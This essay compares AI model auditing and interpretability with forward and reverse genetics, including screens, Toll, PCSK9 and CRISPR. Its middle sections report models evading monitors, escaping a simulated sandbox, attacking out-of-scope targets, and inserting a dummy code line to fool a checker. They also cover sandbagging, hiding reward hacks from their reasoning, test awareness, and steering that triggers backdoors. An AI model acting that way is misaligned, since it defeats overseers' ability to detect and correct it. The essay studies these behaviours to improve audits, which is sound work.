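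In an imaginary example, researchers have a model play a shop assistant, telling it to hide a product's defects in half the prompts and to be honest in the rest. They subtract the model's mean activation on the honest prompts from its mean activation on the deceptive ones and call the result *v*. On new prompts of the same kind, *v* separates deceptive answers from honest ones 97% of the time. On a set of prompts that tempt the model to lie, subtracting *v* reduces lying from 60% to 20%. The researchers claim to have found the model's deception direction.

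**Random baselines.** The researchers repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and get a direction that separates the answers 91% of the time. Most of the original accuracy could therefore have come from words in the prompts, such as "hide".

They also need to compare the steering with other directions of the same strength. Random directions are too weak a control, because in a space of 4,000 dimensions a random direction barely overlaps with any given direction that the model uses (the cosine is typically only about 0.016). The comparison should include directions for unrelated contrasts, such as formal and informal writing, that do as much general damage as *v*. Gong and colleagues used a similar control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the real set on several measures, including the damage caused by removing them. Removing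 these sets did not reveal the backups.

In the imaginary case, 99 comparison directions leave the lying rate between 45% and 62%. If *v* were just another direction of this kind, it would have a 1% chance of giving the lowest rate of the 100. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but *v* might still represent something other than deception.

**Held-out data of a different kind** can reveal a correlate that all examples from the original source share, which new examples from that source can't. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about geography that perfectly identified lies about science and history, but the lies shared a template that the probe may have learned to recognize. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses a harder test, training probes on role-played deception and evaluating them on insider trading and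 sandbagging.

The researchers studying the shop assistant test *v* on lies the model told without being instructed to, and on honest answers that discuss fraud. It misses half the lies and flags 70% of the honest answers. They then build another direction from honest and deceptive answers matched for how often they mention dishonesty and how often they follow instructions. The new direction detects 85% of the lies and flags 8% of the honest answers.

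The new direction is less impressive for steering, where it reduces lying from 60% to 30%. The researchers check each of the 100 prompts and find that steering stopped 34 lies and caused four new ones. They also have to repeat the random baselines, because the earlier results were for a different direction.

**Ablation followed by restoration.** Next, the researchers remove each prompt's own activity along the new direction and substitute the average from honest prompts, which keeps the activity within its natural range. Lying falls to 32%. They then insert the average from other deceptive prompts, because putting back what they removed would only undo the edit. Lying returns to 57%. An equally large change along an unrelated direction brings it only to 34%.

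This is good evidence that activity along the direction is enough to restore the lying. It doesn't show that the direction is the usual cause, just as emilin RNA rescued fish in which a different gene was blocked. If the ablation had done almost nothing, the researchers should have repeated it with later layers held at their original outputs, to check whether self-repair was hiding an effect.

The researchers can also borrow a test from geneticists, who inject a morpholino into fish that already lack the gene it targets. They apply the same steering to questions about capital cities, where lying isn't expected, so any change in the answers is a side effect. Accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, so the side effects seem small, at least on easy questions.

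**Predictions made before the intervention.** It is easy to explain a result after seeing it. Ahmad and colleagues partly avoided this problem by fitting their lines to three signal strengths and fixing them before measuring two strengths in between. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a part's contribution varied. This was a fairly easy test, as they acknowledge, because many smooth curves through the three points would have made similar predictions.

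A claim about deception should be tested with riskier predictions, so the researchers write down three before running more experiments. Steering at half strength should reduce lying to about 45%. The rate of honest mistakes should stay at 12%, because a model that is wrong by mistake isn't deceiving anyone. Steering should also make the model less likely to mislead customers by leaving out a defect, which is deception without a false statement.

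Lying falls to 47% and honest mistakes stay at 12%, but the model leaves out defects as often as before. The researchers should now say that the direction helps cause false statements that the model has a reason to make, and stop calling it the deception direction. There may be no single deception direction, just as a psychiatric diagnosis may have no single cause. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that matching probes to particular kinds of deception could improve detection over three times as much as using the best single probe.

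## Finding failures that no test has yet shown

The researchers studying the shop assistant could apply their controls only because the model had already lied. Someone who distrusts behavior-first research could turn this into a general argument:

1. Behavior-first researchers need a behavior to start from.
2. A dangerous model may behave well in every test and do harm only later, when it gets the chance.
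3. Behavior-first researchers may therefore not notice the danger until the harm is done.
4. Component-first researchers can examine a model's parts however well it behaves, so they could find the danger in time.

A commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* imagines a model that passes every test anyone can devise while keeping its harmful thoughts private, perhaps by encrypting them. Tests can also be unreliable simply because a model recognizes them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. In one task it falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but Apollo thought that low rates like this were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognized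 tests and Apollo had only three days for the evaluation.

The first and last steps are weaker, and genetics helps to show why.

### Genes whose loss normally shows nothing

A fly that has lost one of its two copies of a gene usually looks normal, and a fly that has lost both may die before its eyes develop. Geneticists can get around both problems with a sensitized screen, in which they first weaken the process they are studying so that losing just one copy of a gene can have a visible effect.

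In 1991 Michael Simon, Gerald Rubin and colleagues did this with signaling in the fly's eye. Each small unit of the eye needs a signal from a protein called Sevenless to form one of its light-sensing cells. The team used flies with a temperature-sensitive version of Sevenless and kept them at a temperature where barely enough signal got through. Suppose the cell needs 40 units of signal, and a normal fly has 100 while a weakened fly has 50. Halving the supply of another protein in the pathway might halve the signal. The normal fly would then have 50 units and its eye would look normal, but the weakened fly would have 25 and the cell would be missing.

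The screen identified seven genes. One encodes Ras, a protein often mutated in human cancers, and another encodes a protein that activates Ras. Flies need Ras in much of the body, so a search for flies with no working copy would have produced dead embryos and revealed little about the eye.

Sensitized screens also save a lot of work. *A modifier screen in the Drosophila eye* describes a search for genes that help a gene called *Glued* to build nerve connections. A direct search would have meant breeding a separate stock for each mutation, then dissecting and staining the nervous systems of adult flies. The researchers instead made a defective Glued protein in the eye, which left the eye small and disordered, and looked for mutations that changed its appearance in the first generation. This method is quick enough to screen very large numbers of flies, and *A Gain-of-Function Germline Mutation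 in Drosophila ras1 Affects Apoptosis and Cell Fate* reports eye screens of 170,000 and 300,000.

The genes a screen finds depend on how researchers weaken the fly. In *A new strategy for isolating genes controlling dosage compensation in Drosophila*, halving the dose of four genes already known to matter had no consistent effect on the first flies the researchers tried. A screen of those flies would probably have missed all four. *Exploiting codon usage identifies intensity-specific modifiers of Ras/MAPK signaling in vivo* used one set of flies with strong Ras signaling and another with weak signaling to find genes that affected only one set.

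Disabling a second gene is another way to expose a hidden one. *Conserved rules govern genetic interaction degree across species* uses the term "synthetic lethality" for cases where neither of two mutations kills a cell but the combination does. Geneticists also look for milder effects, by comparing a double mutant's growth with what they would expect if the two mutations acted separately. If deleting gene A leaves yeast colonies at 90% of normal size and deleting gene B leaves them at 80%, deleting both should leave them at 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The interaction score is the difference between the observed and expected sizes:

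*ε* = *f*(AB) − *f*(A)*f*(B)

If the double mutant reaches only 30%, the score is 0.30 − 0.72 = −0.42. *Dominance from the perspective of gene–gene and gene–chemical interactions* describes a strict cutoff under which a pair counts as interacting negatively if the score is below −0.12 and the result is statistically significant.

Michael Costanzo and colleagues tested about 5.4 million pairs of yeast genes in 2010 and found more than 100,000 interactions, or about one for every 50 pairs. By 2016 they had tested about 23 million pairs, covering nearly all yeast genes. The results suggested functions for many genes that nobody had understood.

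These are still searches by trait, since the researchers looked at eyes or measured colonies. The first step of the argument is therefore too strong, because researchers who start from a trait need only one they can provoke, even if the normal organism doesn't show it. They still have to choose what to measure, though. *mSphere of Influence*, a commentary on the yeast maps, quotes an old adage in genetics, "You get what you screen for." Two genes that have no joint effect on colony size may still jointly affect another trait. Some effects may also need three mutations, and 6,000 genes form about 36 billion groups of three.

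### The decline of readable reasoning

AI developers have been able to notice what their tests miss more easily, by reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. If a model writes that it will fail a test on purpose, developers don't have to infer this from its score. The method still looked fairly secure in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that models' poor control over this text made it harder for them to hide anything in it.

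Six months later, OpenAI reported a large increase in its models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of the system card, quotes the test results. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on their work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. Earlier models had managed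 only problems that would take six minutes. AISI had warned in September that Astra's score might be too high, because the model might have seen some of the problems in training.

In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

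Training that puts pressure on a model's reasoning can make the model leave more of its reward hacks out of that reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety document about a small experiment with this kind of training, in which the share of hacks left out rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run without this pressure, how often the model mentioned hacking stayed about the same.

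Most of the results on Astra and Mythos 5.2 come from tests in which the model was told to evade a monitor or control its reasoning, so they show what the models can do, not how often they do it. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But a model can fail a test on purpose without much reasoning, and OpenAI doubts its ability to reliably catch Astra doing this.

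The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) links better reasoning without written steps to stronger base models, and Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. Training may help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about the final output, and monitors became better at reading three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made worse. Nobody has yet shown that this would work on a model like Astra. OpenAI says developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

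### Provoking and reading hidden behavior

Some of those ways resemble a sensitized screen. The simplest is to put the model in a situation where a small weakness would show. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded it more explicitly, Astra did so in two of 500. At that rate, a test of 50 runs would miss the behavior about 82% of the time. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks.

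Researchers can also disturb the model itself without deciding in advance what they want to see. Andrew Mack and Alex Turner described such a method in 2024. They looked for a direction *v* that, when added to a model's activations at an early layer, changes its activity at a later layer as much as possible:

maximize |*h*late(*h* + *v*) − *h*late(*h*)|, with |*v*| = *R*

Fixing the length *R* keeps the search from simply making *v* larger. Repeating the search produces many different directions. The researchers read what the model writes under each one, much as Brenner looked through his worms for odd movement. Using a single prompt, they found directions that overrode safety training and others that set off a backdoor, a planted behavior that normally needs a secret trigger.

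A cruder version adds random noise to the weights. Noise normally lowers a model's test scores, but in 2024 Cameron Tice and colleagues found that it could raise the scores of models told to underperform. The noise presumably disrupted the underperformance more than their underlying ability.

A model has far too many directions for researchers to try steering with each one. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behavior, so researchers could skip many features that would have no effect. False alarms are a bigger problem. Almost any model might write something alarming if researchers pushed its activations hard enough, and an odd output under steering doesn't show that the model would ever produce it without steering. Researchers should at least apply the same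 disturbances to a similar model that they have good reason to think doesn't have the flaw. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a targeted version of this approach, and it raised the same doubt about whether the model would behave that way without steering.

Reading out concepts that a model doesn't put into words avoids this problem because researchers don't change the model. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* describes a case from Anthropic's tests. The model used macros, small automated scripts, in a task that prohibited them. It then added a line of code, "No_macro_used=True", that did nothing. Its written reasoning didn't mention this, but the output of a tool that turns activations into words described a trick to hide intent from an automated checker. A careful person reading the code might also have become suspicious, but the tool's output suggested what the line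 was for.

Such readings now cover whole audits. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, internal evidence suggested that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's internal activity showed awareness that some of its reckless actions were transgressions as it carried them out. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice, and the figure was still 43%, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a model that behaves a little more carefully in 43% of tests is much less worrying than one that would have done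 serious harm in a few of them had it not suspected a test.

A third approach is to compare a model before and after training and look for what is new. A February 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. It can separate the features both models share from those only one has. Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that began to misbehave widely after training on narrowly bad examples. They compared its features before and after this training and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehavior most strongly.

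Wang and colleagues already knew that the model misbehaved. Julian Minder and colleagues, also in 2025, showed that comparing two versions of a model can work without this knowledge. After narrow training, the average change in a model's activations on the first few words of unrelated text was enough to reveal what the training had been about. However, the change may be this revealing only because the training was so narrow. Comparison also can't reveal a flaw that both versions have.

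### What a complete list of parts would miss

The last step of the argument assumes that researchers who understood every part of a model would recognize the dangerous ones, but many dangerous behaviors could be built from ordinary parts. A useful model has to recognize tests, because people ask it to help write them, and has to know what a wrong answer looks like, because people ask it to correct their mistakes. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, needs little more than a connection between these two abilities.

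Yeast geneticists had the full list of genes years before Costanzo's first map. They couldn't tell from the list which pairs of mutations would be lethal together, so they made the double mutants and measured how they grew. The same search would be much larger in a neural network. A single token in the largest Gemma 3 model can depend on about 286,000 neurons, which form some 41 billion pairs, and researchers would still have to choose a behavior to measure for each pair.

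The list did make it possible to search the yeast gene pairs systematically. Component-first researchers could narrow the search in a network by finding which parts connect to each other. They would still have to identify a dangerous combination by what the model does, or would do under some condition. And if a search through the parts finds nothing, researchers need to know how often it would have found a dangerous combination if one existed, just as they do with a behavioral test.

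### How much a clean audit proves

Researchers can estimate this by planting flaws. If auditors who don't know the answers find 18 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate *d* for flaws of that kind is about 90%. Suppose there was a probability *p* that a model had such a flaw before the audit, and the auditors never report one that isn't there. If they find nothing, the probability that the flaw is present anyway is

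*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

With *p* at 10%, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 1.1% if the detection rate is 90%, but only to 7.2% if the rate is 30%. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of attempts, and a detection rate of 58% would lower the probability to about 4.5%.

A detection rate is uncertain when it is estimated from only a few flaws. Auditors who found all 14 planted flaws could still have a true detection rate as low as 81%, at the 95% confidence level. Repeating an audit helps, but it helps less if every attempt tends to miss the same flaws.

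A larger problem is that real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Minder and colleagues' result suggests that narrow training may make planted flaws unusually easy to spot. Fly geneticists also test their methods on known cases before a large screen. *Identification of the Wallenda JNKKK as an Alk suppressor* first tested genes already known to matter, including the one for Ras, and confirmed that losing one copy changed the eye. Such checks can also show what a method misses. In the study of strong and weak Ras signaling, fewer flies survived with a mutation known to strengthen Ras's effects, but the mutation made no clear difference to the eye, so a team looking only at eyes would have missed its effect.

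Developers also need a basis for estimating *p*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company bases this on its alignment tests, experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, and how it trained the models in question. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. Anthropic also concedes that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would lower the real detection rate.

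If several teams audit the same model, they can estimate how many flaws they all missed. Suppose one team finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists. If the audits are independent, the second team should find the same share of the first team's flaws as of all *N* flaws, so *m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N* and

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15. Together the teams have found 14 different flaws, so about one is left to find.

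Like the missed-gene formula, this gives too low a number when some flaws are harder to find than others. For example, a model might have ten easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds ten flaws, and 8.2 of them are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 12 flaws. The teams have found almost that many between them, so they would conclude that they were nearly finished when about eight flaws were left, nearly all of them hard.

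Teams that use different methods are less likely to miss the same flaws, so one might question the model while another examines its activations. But the estimate can't include a kind of flaw that none of the audits can detect. If the model also had five flaws that appeared only after some event that hasn't happened yet, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 12.

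## How forward and reverse genetics came together

Auditors who use different methods can find flaws that one method alone would miss, and geneticists have gained similarly from combining forward and reverse genetics. In the three cases below, researchers switched between the two several times before they reached a result that mattered for medicine. They worked on one gene at a time, often with some luck. Later researchers designed experiments that work in both directions at once.

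### Toll: from fly embryos to human immunity

A fly embryo needs the Toll gene to tell its belly from its back. The mother supplies the gene's product in the egg, so geneticists found Toll by breeding mutant females and examining their embryos. This was forward genetics, and *The Role of Toll Like Receptors in Pregnancy* dates the work to 1985. Weiss and O'Neill (2022), in *Of Flies and Men*, explain that embryos without Toll had no belly-to-back organization. When researchers injected material from normal eggs, the injection site determined the embryo's orientation.

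After sequencing Toll, researchers noticed that part of its protein resembled a human receptor for interleukin-1, a signal that causes inflammation. Other proteins in the fly pathway also had human relatives involved in inflammation. Examining embryos would not have suggested that Toll had anything to do with infection.

In 1996 Bruno Lemaitre, Jules Hoffmann and colleagues tested this idea by reverse genetics. They infected flies carrying mutations in Toll and related genes, which fly geneticists had already collected. Flies without working Toll made much less of an antifungal peptide and died more easily from fungal infections. Their defenses against bacteria depended largely on a different pathway.

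The next step also started from a gene. In 1997, Ruslan Medzhitov, Charles Janeway and colleagues identified a human gene, now called TLR4, by its similarity to Toll. They didn't know what normally activated its protein, so they built a version that was always active. This version switched on several genes that cause inflammation.

Meanwhile, other researchers had been working toward the same gene, starting from a trait. In 1965 two of them reported that a strain of laboratory mice survived doses of lipopolysaccharide (LPS) that killed other mice. LPS is a molecule in the outer membrane of many bacteria, and the body's reaction to it can be fatal. Crosses later traced the resistance to a single gene in a region covering about an eighth of chromosome 4. The resistant mice were also more likely to die from infections with bacteria that carry LPS, presumably because their immune systems detected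 the bacteria too late.

Bruce Beutler tried almost everything else before he tried to find the gene by mapping it. For example, he looked for a protein missing from the resistant mice and tried to make antibodies against the normal version. He told the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* that he had tried to avoid positional cloning. He turned to it in 1993, when researchers had published only 317 markers of the most useful kind for the whole mouse genome.

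In *How Mammals Sense Infection*, Beutler (2011) describes the search that followed. His team exposed each mouse's immune cells to LPS and measured how much tumor necrosis factor (TNF), an inflammatory signal, they released. They retested mice with unclear results because one mistake could have led the team to search the wrong part of the chromosome. The team had more than 2,000 chances to observe a crossover, but hardly any occurred in a stretch of about five million DNA letters, where the mouse's average rate would have produced around 50. The team therefore couldn't narrow the region further and had to search all of it.

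Nobody had sequenced the mouse genome yet, so the team had to copy the region in overlapping pieces and look for genes in each piece. Many apparent genes were false leads, such as broken copies of genes that worked elsewhere. The team thought the region was 2.6 million letters long, but it was about 5.8 million, and Beutler admits they might have thought twice if they had known. Other laboratories had suggested at least six candidates for the gene or its product. Beutler ignored these candidates so that they wouldn't distract from the search, and none turned out to be right.

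The team had covered about 90% of the region when it found Tlr4, the mouse version of the gene that Medzhitov and Janeway had studied. Alexander Poltorak, Beutler and colleagues reported in *Defective LPS signaling in C3H/HeJ and C57BL/10ScCr mice* (1998) that a mutation in the resistant mice changed one amino acid in the protein. A second resistant strain had no working copy of the gene. Two independent mutations in the same gene made a coincidence unlikely.

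Medzhitov and Janeway had found a receptor without knowing what it detected. The mouse geneticists had known since the 1960s what the mice failed to detect, but they had not found the receptor responsible. Fly experiments had already linked this family of genes to infection, which connected the two findings. A reverse geneticist who knocked out Tlr4 in a clean laboratory might have seen nothing unusual, since a mouse hardly needs the gene until it encounters bacteria.

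### PCSK9: from families with high cholesterol to a drug

The second case began with families whose members inherited very high levels of LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries. Geneticists knew of two genes that could cause this, but some families had mutations in neither. In 1999 a French team led by Catherine Boileau used a forward search to link the trait in one such family to a region of chromosome 1, though this first result was slightly wrong.

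Abifadel, Varret and colleagues (2003), in *Mutations in PCSK9 cause autosomal dominant hypercholesterolemia*, explain that one boundary of the region had been based on a man who seemed to have the disease without the nearby marker. When the team examined the family again, he turned out to have an unusual rise in other blood fats and no longer met the definition of the disease. The gene was outside that boundary. Tests on 29 members of a second family pointed to the correct region, which contained 41 genes.

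Nabil Seidah's laboratory in Montreal had reached one of the 41 from the other direction. It studied a family of enzymes that cut other proteins, and in 2002 it searched for unknown members by looking for similar sequences. Seidah (2017) recalls in *The PCSK9 revolution and the potential of PCSK9-based therapies to reduce LDL-cholesterol* that the laboratory found a ninth member, now called PCSK9, but didn't know what it did. The laboratory found high levels of the gene's RNA in the liver, which regulates cholesterol, and located the gene in the region that Boileau's team was searching. The two groups began to work together.

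The French team found a mutation in PCSK9 in all 12 affected members of the second family, and in one relative whose cholesterol was only fairly high. They did not find it in 200 chromosomes from unrelated people. Another family with high cholesterol had a different PCSK9 mutation.

PCSK9 was a plausible cause, as the candidate genes for depression had been, but plausibility counted for much more here because the team had already narrowed the search by mapping the trait. Suppose a plausible gene is 20 times as likely as any other to be the cause. If one of 20,000 genes is responsible, the plausible gene has only about a 0.1% chance of being the right one. If one of 41 is responsible, its chance is about 33%. Even 33% is not proof, so the mutations in the families mattered.

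The next steps started from the gene. *A narrative review of PCSK9 inhibitors* describes mouse experiments from 2004 in which researchers made the liver produce extra PCSK9. The mice had fewer LDL receptors, which remove cholesterol from the blood, and their LDL cholesterol rose. This suggested that the mutations in the French families made PCSK9 too active, and that blocking it might lower cholesterol.

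In 2005, Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues looked for naturally occurring mutations in PCSK9 by sequencing the gene in people with unusually low LDL cholesterol. The study looks like forward genetics because they chose people by a trait. But they had the gene in mind from the start, so it counts as reverse genetics under the rule Nagy and colleagues used for borderline cases. They found two mutations that disable one copy of the gene. About 2% of the African Americans in their larger study had one of these mutations, and the carriers' LDL cholesterol was about 40% lower on average.

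In 2006 the same group reported how often people with such mutations developed coronary heart disease over 15 years. Among Black participants, carriers had an 88% lower risk. That figure is imprecise because only one of the 85 carriers developed the disease, when about eight would have been expected. But a milder and more common mutation in white participants also lowered the risk, by 47%. Researchers have since found a few people with no working PCSK9. One of them, a woman whose LDL level was about one-seventh or one-eighth of normal, was apparently healthy.

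This was much better evidence than a drug company usually has before testing a drug in people. The mutations showed that lowering PCSK9 prevented disease and that people could live for decades with little PCSK9. The first drugs were antibodies that block the protein. European regulators approved one in July 2015, as reported in AJMC's *FDA Approves Alirocumab, First of Cholesterol-Fighting PCSK9 Inhibitors to Hit US Market* (2015). Regeneron (2015) announced the first US approval a few days later, 12 years after the discovery of the mutations. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) approved the first PCSK9 drug taken as a tablet.

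### BCL11A: treating sickle cell disease through another gene

Biochemists had known the amino acid change behind sickle cell disease since the 1950s, but the first gene-editing treatment for the disease acts on another gene, which geneticists found by studying a different trait.

Before birth, red blood cells contain fetal hemoglobin, which lacks the chain that the sickle mutation alters. Most people nearly stop making it in infancy. Doctors had noticed that sickle cell patients who keep making a lot of it tend to have milder disease, so geneticists wanted to know why some adults make more than others.

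The forward step came in 2007 and 2008, when genome-wide association studies linked the amount of fetal hemoglobin to variants in BCL11A, a gene that nobody had connected with hemoglobin. Most traits studied this way depend on thousands of tiny effects, but the BCL11A variants accounted for about 15% of the variation in fetal hemoglobin between people, according to the 2007 study.

Vijay Sankaran, Stuart Orkin and colleagues then used reverse genetics. In 2008 they reduced the amount of BCL11A in developing human red blood cells, and the cells made more fetal hemoglobin. The gene had evidently been keeping fetal hemoglobin production switched off. In 2011 the Orkin laboratory disabled BCL11A in the red blood cells of mice with sickle cell disease, which corrected most signs of the disease.

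Disabling the whole BCL11A gene in patients would be risky because other cells, including some immune cells, need it. The variants found in the association studies suggested a way around this. In 2013 Daniel Bauer, Orkin and colleagues showed that these variants lie in an enhancer, a piece of DNA that controls how active a gene is. This enhancer controls BCL11A in developing red blood cells but isn't needed in the immune cells they tested. Researchers who had started from the protein would have had little reason to look for this enhancer.

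In 2015, Matthew Canver and colleagues searched the enhancer for the spot where damage would affect it most. They used CRISPR, a gene-editing method in which a short guide RNA leads the protein Cas9 to a matching place in the DNA, where it cuts. The cell usually repairs the cut with small errors. The team made guides for almost every place in the enhancer where Cas9 could cut, often only a few letters apart, and gave each cell one guide. They then sorted the cells by how much fetal hemoglobin they made and sequenced the guides in each group. Guides that were common among the cells with a lot of fetal hemoglobin had led Cas9 to parts of the DNA that the enhancer needs to work. The most sensitive spot included a short sequence that the protein GATA1 binds.

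In this experiment, the researchers chose where to cut, as in reverse genetics, and then picked out cells by a trait, as in forward genetics. The GATA1 site it identified became the target of Casgevy, a treatment that British and US regulators approved in late 2023. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, have the site edited, destroy the remaining stem cells with chemotherapy and return the edited ones. Of the 31 patients in the main trial who had been followed long enough, 29 had gone at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

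Geneticists often retell these three cases because they worked, so the cases are weak evidence of how often combining methods succeeds. Decades of work in both directions, for example, have not yet produced an approved drug that slows Huntington's disease. The three cases are better evidence of what each direction contributed. Starting from a trait showed which genes mattered for health, and starting from a gene showed how those genes acted and whether blocking them would help.

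### From a mapped region to a list of genes

Beutler's team had spent years copying and sequencing one region of chromosome 4. After researchers published a draft of the mouse genome in 2002, a team that had mapped a trait could look up the genes in its region on a computer. Beutler writes that his team's collection of overlapping DNA pieces was the largest ever made for such a search in mice, and that nobody is likely to build another that size. The human genome similarly helped Boileau's team, which could start with a list of 41 genes.

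The list also showed how much was left to do. Hiesinger and Hassan (2005), in *Genetics in the Age of Systems Biology*, estimated that geneticists had described mutants for fewer than a quarter of the genes in worms, flies or mice. Even if they described 50 more fly genes every month, an unrealistically fast rate, they would not finish before 2021.

A quicker option was to silence all the genes on the list and see which ones affected a chosen trait. Kamath and colleagues had already done this in worms, and others did it in fly and human cells. Hiesinger and Hassan asked how different such a survey was from a forward screen. It differs mainly at the start, because researchers know beforehand which gene they are silencing. They still select the genes that change the trait, as they would in a forward screen.

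In human cells, however, silencing was often unreliable. The RNA could silence the wrong genes, or silence the right one only partly. In 2008 three groups searched for human genes that HIV needs to infect cells. Each reported more than 200, but only three genes were on all three lists. The groups used different cells and measured infection differently, so some disagreement was to be expected, but an overlap that small meant that many of the genes were probably false positives or that each screen had missed most of the real ones.

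### CRISPR screens of the whole genome

CRISPR made such screens much more reliable, because a cut can disable a gene completely. The first genome-wide CRISPR screens in human cells appeared in 2014, and one used 64,751 guides to target 18,080 genes.

A year later, Oren Parnas, Aviv Regev and colleagues used the method on nearly the same trait that Beutler had followed. They took immune cells from mice and used a virus to deliver about 126,000 guides for roughly 22,000 genes, usually one guide per cell. They exposed the cells to LPS, stained them for TNF, sorted them into high-TNF and low-TNF groups, and sequenced the guides in each. If a guide was much more common in the low-TNF group than in the high-TNF group, cells probably needed its target gene to respond to LPS.

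The strongest results included Tlr4 and several other genes already known to work with it. The team also found dozens of genes that nobody had linked to the response. It didn't have to map anything, because the guide in each cell identified the gene.

Using several guides for each gene protects against chance results, much as independent mutations do in animals. Suppose each guide has a 1% chance of looking important when it isn't. Of 126,000 guides, about 1,260 would be misleading. If each gene has six guides and their errors are independent, about 30 genes would have at least two misleading guides, but only 0.4 genes on average across the whole genome would have three or more. A gene with three or more strong guides is therefore very unlikely to be a fluke. The calculation doesn't cover errors that affect every guide for a gene, such as a general response to cut DNA.

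A CRISPR screen still misses genes that don't affect the chosen trait and genes whose loss the cell can compensate for. It also works best on cells in a dish, because nobody can sort millions of living mice by behavior.

### Measuring thousands of traits at once

Perturb-seq, which several groups introduced in 2016, removes the need to choose one trait in advance. Researchers alter a different gene in each cell, then measure the RNA from thousands of genes in that cell and identify the guide it received. The result for each altered gene is a profile:

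profile = average RNA levels in cells with the gene silenced − average RNA levels in control cells

This is the same difference of means that interpretability researchers use to find a steering direction, except that each number corresponds to a known gene. If silencing two genes produces similar profiles, the genes probably have related functions.

In 2022 Joseph Replogle, Jonathan Weissman and colleagues silenced almost 10,000 genes, one at a time, in a line of human leukemia cells. These were nearly all the genes active in those cells. They did the same for a smaller set of essential genes in a second kind of cell. Across both experiments they measured the RNA in more than 2.5 million cells, typically over 100 for each gene. About 30% of the genes in the larger experiment clearly changed the cells' RNA when silenced.

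The profiles revealed the functions of genes that researchers had barely studied. One had only a placeholder name, C7orf26, which records its position on chromosome 7. Its profile closely matched those of the genes for several parts of Integrator, a group of proteins that helps process RNA, and further experiments showed that its protein belongs to that group. The team also used the same data to study questions it had not planned for. It found genes whose loss makes cells gain or lose whole chromosomes, and showed that cells adjust the activity of their mitochondrial genes differently under different kinds of stress.

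The other 70% of genes may still matter under other conditions, as most yeast genes did. Noise can also hide small effects when there are only about 100 cells per gene.

Later datasets are larger and cover more conditions. In 2025 the company Xaira Therapeutics released X-Atlas/Orion, with about eight million cells from two human cell lines. Late that year, a group that included Jonathan Pritchard, who had helped propose the omnigenic model, reported an experiment on about 22 million human T cells, a kind of immune cell, at rest and after stimulation. Stimulating the cells can reveal genes that matter only during an immune response. Tahoe-100M, also from 2025, has about 100 million cancer cells, but its makers treated the cells with drugs instead of altering particular genes.

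### Four conditions for the merger

These experiments depend on four things that geneticists did not always have. Yeast researchers had all four more than ten years before anyone had them for human cells.

| Condition | Yeast | Human cells |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly complete list of genes | 1996 | 2001 (draft) to 2003 |
| A cheap way to alter any gene on the list | 2002, with the deletion collection | About 2004 with silencing, 2014 with CRISPR |
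| A trait that researchers can measure at scale | By 2002, growth measured with barcodes | Cell sorting since the 1970s; RNA profiles for most active genes in 2022 |
| A reliable link from each alteration to its effect | 2002 | 2014, with several CRISPR guides per gene |

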